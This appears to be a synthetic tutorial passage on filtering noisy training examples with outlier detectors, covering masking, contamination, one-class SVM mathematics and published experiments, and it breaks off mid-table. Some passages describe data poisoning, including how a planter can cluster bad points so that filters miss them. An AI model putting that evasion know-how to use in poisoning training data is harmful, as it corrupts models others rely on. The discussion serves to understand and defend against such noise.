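# Filtering noisy training examples with outlier detectors, and where the filters fail

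## What an outlier filter does to a training set

A training set is the collection of examples a machine-learning model learns from. Each example usually pairs an input, such as a photograph or an email, with a label meant to give the right answer. Some examples are wrong, and an outlier filter is a way to find them without checking the whole set by hand. It gives each example an outlier score, which measures how much the example differs from the rest of the data, and then removes the highest-scoring examples, skips them during training or gives them less weight. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993), a manual for quality-control engineers, traces formal rules of this kind back about two hundred years, to a reaction against researchers who threw out any readings that looked suspicious.

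Suppose a packing plant wants a model that tells apples from pears by weight and height. Here are ten made-up examples:

| Row | Weight (g) | Height (mm) | Label | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 74 | apple | correct |
| 2 | 175 | 77 | apple | correct |
| 3 | 181 | 78 | apple | correct |
| 4 | 1,720 | 76 | apple | typing error for 172 g |
| 5 | 470 | 98 | apple | correct: a rare, very large cooking apple |
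| 6 | 177 | 103 | pear | correct |
| 7 | 184 | 106 | pear | correct |
| 8 | 171 | 101 | pear | correct |
| 9 | 179 | 104 | apple | wrong label: it is a pear |
| 10 | 176 | 88 | apple | a short pear, planted by someone who wants short pears to pass as apples |

Only rows 4 and 5 look odd, but the noisy examples, meaning those whose input or label is wrong by accident or by design, are rows 4, 9 and 10. Row 9 is labeled an apple but has the measurements of an ordinary pear, so a filter that scores measurements alone can't detect it. Comparing it only with other apples might expose it. Row 10 would probably pass even that comparison, because the person who planted it chose a pear of a plausible size for an apple.

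### How a few bad examples move a model

Ten apples weigh 168, 175, 181, 172, 170, 178, 166, 174, 183 and 173 g, and their mean is 174 g. If a clerk types the fourth weight as 1,720, the mean jumps to 328.8 g, far above any of the real weights. The error of 1,548 g is divided by ten in the mean, but a larger error would move the mean further, without limit. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, measure this weakness with the breakdown value, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to push an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, that share is one value out of n, which approaches 0% as n grows.

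A learning method usually chooses the model with the smallest average loss over the training set, where the loss measures how wrong the model's prediction is on one example (Pfau and Jung, 2024, *Engineering Trustworthy AI*). A few examples with enormous losses can therefore dominate the choice. Rousseeuw and Hubert show this with 47 stars, plotted by surface temperature and light intensity. Most of the stars lie along a band that slopes upward, but four giant stars sit far from the band, and the ordinary least-squares line through all 47 slopes downward. The giants end up no further from that line than some of the ordinary stars, so a search for large errors would not find them. They are also valid measurements of a different type of star.

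### The steps every filter shares

1. Represent each example as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The fruit table already holds such lists. For text and images, engineers usually take the numbers that a pretrained neural network computes internally. *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of 30 detection algorithms on 57 datasets, used the language model BERT for text and the image network ResNet18 for pictures. If the vector omits the thing that is wrong with an example, no later step can recover it.
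2. Fit a detector, a description of where most of the data lie. It can be as plain as a mean and a standard deviation, or an ellipse around the central points, or a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around most of the data.
3. Compute an outlier score for each example. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the average distance to the k closest other examples. Isolation Forest cuts the data at random places and counts how many cuts it takes to leave an example on its own; outliers need few. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of points around an example with the density around its neighbours.
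4. Set a threshold on the score.
5. Remove the examples beyond the threshold, skip them, or down-weight them.

An outlier filter's threshold can make it discard more good examples than bad ones. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, a parameter called "contamination" can control the threshold. The library's guide, *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, describes it as the share of outliers the user expects. If the user sets it to 10% on 10,000 examples of which 200 are bad, the filter flags about 1,000. Even if it catches all 200, it also discards about 800 good examples.

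Published methods carry out the actions in step 5 in different ways. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) remove suspect examples outright, which they call "hard cleaning", without needing to estimate the share of bad data in advance. Their method trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and tracks how closely each reconstruction matches the original early in training. Least trimmed squares skips examples instead, fitting a line by minimizing the sum of only the smallest squared errors. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's star data, this gives a line along the main band. Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, down-weight examples. They give each one the weight exp(−λa), where a measures how isolated the example is from its neighbours on a standardized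 scale and λ sets the strength of the down-weighting. With λ = 1, an example of average isolation (a = 0) has a weight of 1, and one with a = 2 has a weight of 0.14. The weight scales the example's contribution to the loss during fine-tuning.

We judge a filter by comparing the examples it flags with the examples that are actually bad. A false positive is a good example that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and recall is the share of bad examples that the filter flags. If a filter flags rows 4 and 5 of the fruit table, row 5 is a false positive, precision is one half, and recall is one third.

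Raising a filter's recall tends to lower its precision. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe good values with a standard deviation of 1 and bad values with the same centre but a standard deviation of 5. A cutoff at 3 catches only 55% of the bad values, because the rest fall among the good ones. In a set of 950 good values and 50 bad ones, that cutoff flags about 27 bad and 3 good, for a precision near 90%. Lowering the cutoff to 2 raises recall to 69%, but it also flags about 43 good values, and precision falls to about 44%. These figures assume that the true centre and spread are known, which is the best case for this type of filter.

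### Kinds of noise

Random noise comes from accidents, such as a slipped finger, a tired annotator or a faulty sensor. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) separates uniform label noise, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, from class-dependent noise, where some mix-ups are likelier than others. Adversarial noise comes from a person who picks bad examples for their effect, a practice called data poisoning. In the standard worst case, which Pfau and Jung describe, the adversary knows how training is going and can replace each example, with some fixed probability, with anything they like. Then no method can guarantee an error rate below ε unless the share of bad examples stays under ε/(1+ε), which is about 4.8% for a 5% error rate.

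The location of label errors can matter as much as their number. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, changed 20% of the training labels in MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset. A neural network still reached about 100% accuracy when the wrong labels were scattered at random, but only about 80% when the same number were gathered into local groups. They argue that a network's prediction tends to follow the most common label among nearby training examples. Under 20% uniform noise over ten classes, about 82% of the examples in any neighbourhood have the right label and about 2% have each wrong one, so the right label is the most common nearly everywhere. When the errors concentrate in one region, as in their example of an annotator who marks every poodle as a cat, the wrong label is the most common there and the model learns it.

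Concentrated noise is also harder for a filter to detect. According to scikit-learn's guide, outliers "cannot form a dense cluster", because the available detectors look for them where data are sparse. Filters are therefore weakest against the most harmful noise, and a network can often tolerate the scattered errors they are more likely to catch, even without filtering.

### Contamination and masking

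An outlier detector usually learns what normal data looks like from the same training set it filters, including the bad examples. The presence of these examples in the detector's training data is called contamination. Designers of detectors commonly assume a clean training set, but *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this assumption rarely holds in practice because anomalies are typically unknown beforehand.

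A familiar rule, which flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, shows the effect. A value's z-score is its distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations. In the crate with the typing error, the mean is 328.8 g and the standard deviation is 488.8 g, up from 5.5 g. The 1,720 g apple therefore has a z-score of (1,720 − 328.8)/488.8, or 2.85, and the rule does not flag it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give the largest possible z-score among n values as (n−1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten values, so the rule would not flag an entry of 17,200 g either.

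Several bad values make matters worse, because each one inflates the standard deviation for the others. Statisticians call this masking. Take n values, of which k share the same extreme value M while the rest are 0. The mean is kM/n, so each extreme value lies M(n−k)/n above it. The variance is M²k(n−k)/(n(n−1)). Divide the distance by the square root of the variance and M cancels, leaving

z = √((n−1)(n−k)/(nk)),

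a formula that Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, derive as the ceiling for k outliers. With 100 values and M = 100 it works out like this:

| Extreme values among 100 | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score of each | Flagged at 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 9.90 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 21.9 | 4.34 | yes |
| 10 | 10 | 30.2 | 2.98 | no |
| 20 | 20 | 40.2 | 1.99 | no |

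Chamness and Traylor came to the formula through data on more than 600,000 disk drives, arranged in groups of 14. No drive had a z-score above 3.474, which is 13/√14, the highest score possible in a group of that size. The team that supplied the data had attributed the limit to physical causes. If two drives in a group slow down equally, neither can score above 2.36, and these groups lose data when a third drive fails.

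More data fixes this only if the number of outliers stays the same. By the formula, five outliers can reach a cutoff of 4 only in a set of at least 86 values (the paper prints 55, which does not satisfy its own equation). But a larger training set usually contains more bad examples. If they remain a fixed fraction f of the set, the largest possible z-score approaches √((1−f)/f), which is 3 at f = 10%. So if a tenth of the examples share one extreme value, the three-standard-deviation rule flags none of them, however large the set is.

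A filter that removes the most extreme value, recomputes and repeats can still miss outliers, because it may stop at the first step. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a reference page from the US standards institute, gives an example with 54 values, the three largest being 5.34, 5.42 and 6.01. The largest scores 3.12, below the critical value of 3.16, so a procedure that tests for one outlier at a time stops there and reports none. A test that keeps removing values up to a preset maximum gets a score of 3.18 at the third step, above the critical value of 3.14, and reports three outliers.

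Contamination also hurts far more elaborate detectors. Bershtman and Cohen compared detectors on 47 datasets, both with clean reference data and with reference data that still contained anomalies. They measured AUROC, the chance (out of 100) that a random anomaly gets a higher outlier score than a random normal example, so 50 is guesswork. Contamination lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 85.1 to 73.9, LOF's from 82.9 to 65.4, the one-class SVM's from 75.6 to 70.1, and Isolation Forest's from 79.6 to 76.4, the smallest drop of the four. The test sets differed somewhat between the two conditions, so the exact drops are uncertain. Scores fall because an anomaly in the reference data gives similar anomalies a close neighbour, so they pass as normal.

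### Rules that use the median and quartiles

A filter can measure the centre and spread with statistics that a few bad values cannot distort. The median is the middle value in sorted order, and the quartiles mark off the lowest and highest quarters. John Tukey's rule flags any value that is below the lower quartile or above the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. For the crate with the typing error, the quartiles are 170 and 181 g, so the limits are 153.5 and 197.5 g, and 1,720 g is far outside them.

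Iglewicz and Hoaglin compared z-scores with scores based on the median and the median distance from it. They used ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 plus 8.2 and 8.3. The two large numbers have z-scores of only 1.87 and 1.91, but their median-based scores are 25.86 and 26.31, well above the suggested cutoff of 3.5.

The median withstands contamination up to nearly 50%, but the distance between quartiles, which Tukey's rule uses, withstands only up to 25%. If 30 of 100 values equal 100 and the rest are 0, the upper quartile is 100, the upper limit rises to 250, and Tukey's rule flags nothing. The rule also raises false alarms on clean data. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that it flags at least one value in 23% of clean samples of 20 and in 52% of clean samples of 100, and skewed data produce more false alarms. Tukey's rule is also hard to extend to long vectors. The minimum covariance determinant,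 a related method for multivariate data, fits an ellipse to the tightest subset of the data, but Rousseeuw and Hubert advise other methods beyond about 20 dimensions, and the vectors from a neural network commonly have hundreds.

### Rare and different

All these filters, robust or not, assume that bad examples are rare and look different from good ones. ADBench tested the first assumption by duplicating anomalies until each appeared up to six times. At six copies, the median unsupervised detector lost 16.43% of its AUROC, while methods that had labels for the anomalies barely changed. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 5 shows why duplicates are hard to detect. If an example has five other identical copies, its average distance to its neighbours is zero, which is the most normal score possible. Down-weighting isolated examples has the same weakness, because bad examples in a tight group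 are not isolated.

The other half of the assumption, that bad examples look different from good ones, is harder to notice when it fails. Iglewicz and Hoaglin list twenty readings, four of them wrong because of an incorrect instrument setting. One of the four, 17.64, stands out, but the other three are hidden among correct values between 7.36 and 7.92. Good data can also look different. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's table of body and brain weights for 28 animal species, the outliers are three dinosaurs, and a filter that removed them would delete correct data. The next seven cases test the assumption on real training sets, starting with a one-class SVM that removes points before a classifier trains on the rest.

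## A one-class SVM that removes points before training

The simplest way to use an outlier filter is to run it before training. A detector scores the whole training set once, a script deletes the flagged points, and the classifier trains on the rest. A popular detector is the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM). Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) designed it for a slightly different problem in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. Given a sample from an unknown distribution, it finds a simple region that a new point from the same distribution will fall outside with probability at most ν (nu), which the user picks beforehand. In a filter, ν sets how much of the training set the filter deletes, almost regardless of how much of that set is bad.

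### The boundary and its mathematics

The detector compares points through a kernel, a function that returns a similarity for any two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)),

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. With σ = 10 g, apples of 168 g and 175 g have a kernel value of 0.78, while the 470 g cooking apple from the fruit table has a value of practically 0 with every ordinary apple.

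A kernel value is also an inner product, k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), where Φ maps the data into a space with very many dimensions. The algorithm needs only the kernel values, so it never has to compute Φ. Since k(x, x) = 1, every mapped point lies at distance 1 from the origin. Since k is never negative, no two mapped points are more than a right angle apart. The data therefore all lie to one side of the origin, and a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a flat sheet, can separate them from it.

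The one-class SVM looks for a hyperplane far from the origin that leaves few points on the origin's side. For n training points it solves

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ
subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here w is a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane and ρ is the hyperplane's offset, so the hyperplane lies at distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin. The slack ξᵢ measures how far point i falls short of the boundary, and it is zero for a point on the right side. The factor 1/(νn) sets the penalty on slack, so a small ν heavily penalizes leaving a point outside.

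Solvers usually work on an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one unknown weight per training point. To get there, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each of the first constraints and βᵢ ≥ 0 to each of the second, and set the derivatives with respect to w, ρ and ξᵢ to zero. That gives

w = Σ αᵢΦ(xᵢ),  Σ αᵢ = 1,  αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νn).

Because βᵢ cannot be negative, αᵢ cannot exceed 1/(νn). Substituting these conditions back into the original problem leaves

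minimize ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)
subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ αᵢ = 1.

The decision function for any point x is then

f(x) = sgn(s(x) − ρ), where s(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x).

The quantity s(x) is a weighted average of the similarities between x and the training points. The filter flags x if s(x) is below ρ, so ρ − s(x) serves as the outlier score. Any training point whose weight is strictly between 0 and the cap lies on the boundary, so its s(x) equals ρ.

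### What ν fixes in advance

The limits on the weights αᵢ make ν an upper bound on the fraction of training points that lie outside the boundary. A point outside has positive slack, so the constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0 is not tight and its multiplier βᵢ is zero at the optimum. This puts αᵢ at its maximum, 1/(νn). If m points lie outside, their weights total m/(νn). Since all the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, m cannot exceed νn.

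The same arithmetic gives a lower bound on the number of support vectors, which are the training points with a weight above zero. Each has a weight of at most 1/(νn), so at least νn of them are needed for the weights to sum to 1. With 1,000 points and ν = 0.05, the maximum weight is 0.02, at most 50 points lie outside the boundary, and at least 50 are support vectors.

Every point outside the boundary is a support vector, and the only other support vectors lie exactly on it. In a large sample from a smooth distribution, hardly any points lie exactly on the boundary, so the share of points outside nearly equals the share of support vectors. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, restate the original paper's result that both shares converge to ν if the points come independently from a distribution with a density and the kernel is analytic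 and not constant.

A one-class SVM filter removes roughly a fraction ν of the training points whether or not any of them are wrong. With ν = 0.1, it removes about 1,000 of 10,000 correct examples, mostly from the sparse edges of the data, where rare but valid examples lie. If a fraction f of the set is bad and f is below ν, the filter's precision is at most about f/ν, even when it catches every bad point.

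The bounds also do little to determine where the boundary will run. If σ is so small that the kernel value between any two distinct points is close to 0, the solver gives every point the weight 1/n, all the points lie on the boundary, and the filter removes nothing. Both bounds still hold, because no points are outside and every point is a support vector. A very large σ makes all points look alike. Even the best bandwidth may not be good enough in a limited sample. For a mixture of Gaussian distributions, Thomas and colleagues found no bandwidth at which a one-class SVM, with ν chosen to enclose 95% of the sample, came close to the true 95% region.

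They also note that each value of ν defines a new optimization problem, and the resulting regions are not guaranteed to nest inside one another. The filter may therefore delete a point at ν = 0.05 but keep it at ν = 0.10.

### Three identical noisy points and a fourth

A small example shows how the detector behaves when it is fitted to contaminated data. Suppose there are 100 training points and ν = 0.1, which caps each weight at 1/(0.1 × 100) = 0.1. Most of the points are ordinary, and any two of these have a kernel value of 0.5. The rest are noisy points that are identical to one another, so their kernel value is 1. They are far enough from the ordinary points that the kernel value between the groups is effectively 0.

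Let A be the total weight on the noisy points. The ordinary points are interchangeable, so they share the remaining 1 − A equally, and the dual objective becomes

½[A² + c(1 − A)²], with c = 0.5 + 0.5/(number of ordinary points) ≈ 0.505.

The similarity s is A for a noisy point and c(1 − A) for an ordinary one. Without the cap, the minimum is at A = c/(1 + c) ≈ 0.336, where the two similarities are equal. With the cap, A can be at most 0.1m for m noisy points.

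Three noisy points can have a total weight of at most 0.30, which is short of 0.336, so each takes its full 0.1. Their similarity is 0.30. The ordinary points have a similarity of 0.7 × 0.505, or about 0.354, which is also the boundary, so the filter flags the three noisy points. Four noisy points could have a total weight of 0.40, but the minimum is at 0.336, so each gets 0.084. Every point, noisy or ordinary, then has a similarity of about 0.336 and lies exactly on the boundary, so the filter flags none.

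| Identical noisy points among 100 | Weight on each | Their similarity s | Boundary ρ | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.455 | yes |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.404 | yes |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.354 | yes |
| 4 | 0.084 | 0.336 | 0.336 | no |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.336 | 0.336 | no |

The four points are 4% of the data, and ν = 0.1 would allow ten points outside. But by this arithmetic the filter catches a group of identical points only if m/(νn) is below 0.336, so the group's share of the data must be less than about a third of ν. Catching ten such points would require raising ν to almost 0.30. Scattered noise is much easier to catch. If the noisy points had a kernel value of 0 with one another and with the ordinary points, the filter would flag up to eight of them at ν = 0.1.

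The example is artificial in that its ordinary points are identical, so they all lie on the boundary and the filter never discards any. Real points differ from one another, and the ν-property then pushes the number outside the boundary towards ten. With three noisy points, the filter would also discard about seven good ones.

The noisy points get so much weight because the dual objective is half the squared length of w, which is a weighted average of the mapped points. Vectors that point in different directions have a shorter average than vectors that point the same way, so the solver can lower the objective by giving weight to points unlike the rest. In the example, a w made only of ordinary points has a squared length of 0.505. The solver gives 34% of the weight to the four noisy points, which are 4% of the data, and this cuts the squared length to 0.336. Since s(x) is a weighted sum of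 similarities to the training points, the outliers strongly influence what counts as normal.

This is masking again, this time through the weights instead of an inflated standard deviation, so anyone who plants points on purpose has a reason to cluster them. *LOSDD* (Boiar, Liebig and Schubert, 2022) describes the same pattern in two-dimensional data, where points in sparse regions became support vectors and the boundary bent to enclose them.

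### Çatak's experiment

Çatak (2016), in *Robust Ensemble Classifier Combination Based on Noise Removal with One-Class SVM*, put this filter in front of classifiers on five public datasets with 15,000 to 78,823 training examples each. Memory was part of the motive. A full kernel matrix for the largest set would have about 6.2 billion entries, so Çatak split each training set into 50 parts, which for that set means about 1,600 examples per part. (Streaming one-class SVMs, which update the boundary as examples arrive, avoid the problem differently.) Çatak then processed each part as follows:

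1. Fit a one-class SVM to the inputs, without using the labels, and divide the points into a clean set and a noisy set.
2. Choose the share of points to remove with a rule based on class impurity.
3. Train an ensemble on the clean set with AdaBoost, a method that builds a weighted vote from many classifiers.
4. Combine the ensembles from all the parts, giving each a vote in proportion to its accuracy.

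Splitting the data reduces computation but does not help with masking. If the split is random, a group that makes up 4% of the whole set makes up about 4% of each part, and in the 100-point example the group's share determined whether the noisy points passed.

Çatak chose the share of points to remove with an impurity rule, which takes the place of any direct check that the removed points are bad. Gini impurity is 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k. It is 0 when all points belong to one class and 0.5 when two classes are equally common. The rule picks the removal share that minimizes the impurity of the kept points divided by the impurity of the removed points. In one reported split, these impurities were 0.331 and 0.568, a ratio of 0.583. The rule selected removal shares as high as 60%. Even if a tenth of a dataset were bad and the filter caught all of it, removing 60% would mean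 that five of every six deleted points were good.

A low ratio could mean that the filter removed points from a region where the classes overlap, which may be what Çatak had in mind. It could also mean that the filter removed a small class. Take 1,000 made-up examples, all correct, with 900 in class A and 100 in class B, and let the filter remove 200:

| Removed from A | Removed from B | Impurity of kept points | Impurity of removed points | Ratio |
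|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1.00 |
| 140 | 60 | 0.095 | 0.420 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

A filter that deletes class B entirely gets the best possible ratio, so the rule can favour dropping a minority class. Large removal shares make this easier. By the arithmetic of the 100-point example, a filter with ν = 0.6 can flag a group of up to 20 identical points in 100, so it could remove all of a small, compact class that sits apart from the others. Çatak does not report the classes of the removed points, so whether this happened in the experiment is unknown.

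Çatak measured accuracy over 50 runs, with and without the filter, for three types of classifier: Extra Trees (an ensemble of randomized decision trees), k-nearest neighbours and an ordinary SVM. The paper concludes that filtering significantly improved accuracy in most cases. The results for SensIT Vehicle, the largest dataset, with three classes and 100 attributes, do not fit that description very well:

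| Classifier on SensIT Vehicle | Accuracy with all points | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees | 0.960 | 0.906 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.879 | 0.883 |
| SVM | 0.992 | 0.992 |

After filtering, k-nearest neighbours made about 70 fewer mistakes on the 19,705 test examples. The error rate for Extra Trees more than doubled, from 4.0% to 9.4%, or about 1,080 more mistakes. One plausible reason is that the filter cleans only the training data. The test set still contains unusual examples, and the trees have lost the training points that would have helped them label those. A single stray point is more likely to cause errors in a nearest-neighbour classifier, so that classifier may benefit more from removing such points.

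Çatak added no known noise to the data, so the experiment gives neither precision nor recall for the filter. It also does not compare the filter with deleting the same number of points at random, so it is hard to tell how much of any change comes from which points were removed and how much from training on a smaller set.

### Limiting the weight of outliers

Several modifications keep the basic design but try to stop outliers from shaping the boundary. Amer, Goldstein and Abdennadher (2013) propose two in *Enhancing One-class Support Vector Machines for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. Their robust one-class SVM removes the slack from the minimization and gives each point a fixed allowance, λD̂ᵢ, where D̂ᵢ is the point's distance from the centre of the mapped data, scaled to a maximum of 1, and λ sets the strength. This adds λ Σ αᵢD̂ᵢ to the dual objective, which penalizes weight on distant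 points.

With λ = 0.3, this change lowers both the total weight and the similarity of the four identical noisy points from 0.336 to 0.143. The ordinary points have a similarity of 0.433, so the noisy points now rank last. But the boundary moves to 0.443, which is above the ordinary points too, so the usual decision function would discard all 100 points. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that their change removes the limit on how many points can fall outside the boundary. A user has to treat the output as a ranking and choose a separate cutoff. Boiar and colleagues object that the method abandons the SVM's basic idea of minimizing slack.

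The eta one-class SVM, the other proposal, attaches a switch ηᵢ to each point and minimizes

½‖w‖² − ρ + Σ ηᵢ max(0, ρ − w·Φ(xᵢ)), with each ηᵢ either 0 or 1 and Σ ηᵢ ≥ βn.

A point with ηᵢ = 0 has no influence on the boundary, and β is the smallest share of points that must keep ηᵢ = 1. The algorithm starts with every ηᵢ at 1, fits the boundary, sorts the points by slack, keeps ηᵢ = 1 only for the βn points with the least slack, and repeats until nothing changes. This resembles least trimmed squares, which fits a line using only the points with the smallest errors. The problem is not convex in w and η together, so alternating between them may not find the global optimum. The method also depends on the first fit giving noisy points more slack than good ones. In the 100-point example, four identical noisy points lie on the boundary and have no slack, so sorting by slack does not single them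 out.

Amer and colleagues tested both variants on four datasets in which 1.9% to 3.4% of the points were outliers. The figures are AUROC on the 0–100 scale, with a nearest-neighbour detector for comparison:

| Dataset | Standard one-class SVM | Robust | Eta | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Shuttle | 99.4 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 92.1 |
| Breast cancer | 98.4 | 97.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
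| Satellite | 86.0 | 88.6 | 85.4 | 90.0 |

Amer and colleagues call the eta variant the most promising, but averaged over the four datasets it beats the standard version by less than a tenth of a point. The robust variant is slightly worse than the standard on average. The bigger difference is in speed. On Shuttle, with 46,464 points, the standard detector had 21,374 support vectors and took 747 seconds. The robust variant had 5 support vectors and took 219 seconds, and the eta variant had 8 and took 4 seconds. The data contained few outliers, and the standard detector already scored 98 or more on three of the four sets, so the test left little room for either variant to improve on its scores.

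Another approach keeps the slack but penalises it less for suspect points. Multiplying a point's slack penalty by a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 lowers the cap on αᵢ from 1/(νn) to vᵢ/(νn). If each of the four identical noisy points has a weight of one half, their caps fall to 0.05, their α values can total only 0.20, and the boundary rises to 0.404, so the filter flags all four. It is hard to know which points to trust less. *A weighted one-class support vector machine* (2016) sets the weights from each point's nearest neighbours, with lower weights for points closer to the edge of the data, and reports better results than the standard version and earlier weighting schemes. Such a rule also reduces the influence of good points at the edge. If a point's k nearest neighbours are all copies of it, their positions don't show whether the group lies at an edge, so the noise that most needs a lower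 weight may not get one.

Thomas and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't change the optimization. They train with a deliberately large ν, keep the function s(x), and replace ρ with a new offset, chosen so that the desired share of a held-out sample lies inside the region. They average the results over several random splits. They wanted to estimate the region more accurately from a limited sample, but a large ν also spreads the weights more evenly. At ν = 1, every point has weight 1/n and s(x) is an average of similarities, the same quantity that kernel density estimation uses.

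In the 100-point example, ν = 0.4 lowers the cap on each point's weight to 0.025. The four noisy points then hold only 0.10 of the total weight. Their similarity is 0.10, against 0.455 for the ordinary points, so any offset between those values separates the two groups. The filter still discards whatever share the user asked for, so this repair does not prevent the loss of good data when that share is too high.

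### Scoring each point with the others

The standard method scores each point against a boundary that the point helped to draw. LO-SVM, from Boiar and colleagues, leaves the point out, trains on the rest, and measures how far the point falls outside the new boundary. Their LOSDD version encloses the mapped data in a ball instead of using a hyperplane. The two approaches give the same solution with the Gaussian kernel.

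They illustrate the need for this with two clusters and scattered anomalies, from which each method has to remove 25 points. Deleting the 25 worst-scoring points of a standard one-class SVM all at once removed several points beside a dense cluster and left a loose group of anomalies in one corner. Deleting one point at a time and refitting after each deletion did somewhat better. Scoring every point by leave-one-out only once still missed the corner group, because its members masked one another. Deleting one point at a time and recomputing the leave-one-out scores after each deletion worked best. After 15 deletions, the boundary had split into two, one around each cluster.

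The direct method is very slow because each round of scoring trains one SVM for each of the N points, and training a single SVM takes time proportional to N² or even N³. If the filter removes 1% of the points one at a time, the number of SVMs grows with N². Boiar and colleagues show that leaving out a point with zero weight does not change the solution, so only the support vectors need a new fit. They shorten each new fit by starting from the old solution, with the missing point's weight moved to another point. Removing points in batches saves more time, and batches of five did not noticeably reduce accuracy in their test.

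They compared the methods on six datasets, again using AUROC and also an adjusted average precision, which is 0 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one. Averaged over the six, the results were:

| Method | AUROC | Adjusted average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard one-class SVM | 57.7 | 0.14 |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.8 | 0.32 |
| LOSDD, one point removed | 83.3 | 0.37 |
| LOSDD, 20 points removed one at a time | 83.8 | 0.38 |

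Most of the gain comes from leaving each point out of its own score. Repeated removal adds little on these datasets, although it mattered a great deal in the illustration. The standard detector did poorly, with an AUROC of 4.7 on one dataset, which means that it ranked nearly every outlier as more normal than the good points. This result needs some caution because Boiar and colleagues ran the comparison with a setting equivalent to ν = 1/n, which suits leave-one-out scoring. By the ν-property, a standard one-class SVM with that setting can leave at most one training point outside the boundary, so outliers and good points tie on it. The same type of detector averaged 95.6 on the four datasets of Amer and colleagues.

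Leave-one-out scoring also fails on the 100-point example. When the detector leaves out one of the four identical noisy points, three copies remain, so the boundary still passes through them and the missing point gets an outlier score of exactly zero. An ordinary point gets a score of about 0.0035 when left out, because no exact copy of it remains. The method would therefore delete good points first. Two identical noisy points are enough to produce this result. Boiar and colleagues could not have seen it in their experiments, because they used versions of the datasets with duplicates already removed. Deleting exact duplicates first would not fully solve the problem. If the four noisy points have a kernel value of 0.98 with one another instead of 1, their scores rise only to about 0.0023, still below those of the ordinary points.

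## Skipping or down-weighting points during training

A filter that runs before training evaluates each point once, without using the model being trained. Engineers can instead filter inside the training loop, scoring each example by its loss or gradient under the partly trained model. The score can change the next time the example comes up.

### A weight on each example's loss

Gradient descent trains a model in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters w the opposite way. If a filter gives example i a weight uᵢ between 0 and 1, the step is

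wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η uᵢ ∇fᵢ(wₜ),

where fᵢ is the loss on that example and η is the learning rate. A weight of 1 gives the normal step and a weight of 0.25 gives a quarter of it. A weight of 0 leaves the parameters where they were, so the filter has skipped the example. Over the whole training set, these steps work towards the minimum of the weighted loss

L(w) = (1/n) Σ uᵢ fᵢ(w).

An example whose weight stays at 0 adds nothing to this sum for any w, so keeping it has the same effect as deleting it. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) accordingly treats sample selection as a special case of re-weighting.

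In the crate of apples with the typing error, giving the wrong entry a small training weight removes most of its effect. With squared error as the loss, the best single estimate of an apple's weight is the weighted mean. That estimate is 328.8 g when the wrong entry of 1,720 g has full training weight, 191.2 g when its training weight is 0.1, and 175.9 g at 0.01. At 0 the estimate is 174.2 g, the mean of the other nine apples.

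### A filter on the size of the gradient

A filter in the loop has to decide about each example before it has seen the later ones. Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, study this problem in its general form. Training runs for T rounds. In each round the learning algorithm commits to parameters wₜ inside a region of diameter D, and then a convex loss fₜ arrives with gradient gₜ. Up to k of the rounds are outliers, whose gradients can be of any size. The filter looks only at the norm (the length) of each gradient:

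1. Start with a list of k + 1 zeros.
2. In each round, compare the norm of gₜ with the smallest entry on the list. If the norm is larger, put it in that entry's place.
3. If the norm is more than twice the smallest entry on the updated list, skip the round, so that wₜ₊₁ = wₜ.
4. Otherwise, pass the round to an ordinary learning algorithm, which updates the parameters.

Here is the filter with k = 2 on eight made-up rounds, two of them bad:

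| Round | Gradient norm | Example | Updated list | Twice the smallest entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | good | 0, 0, 1.0 | 0 | skip |
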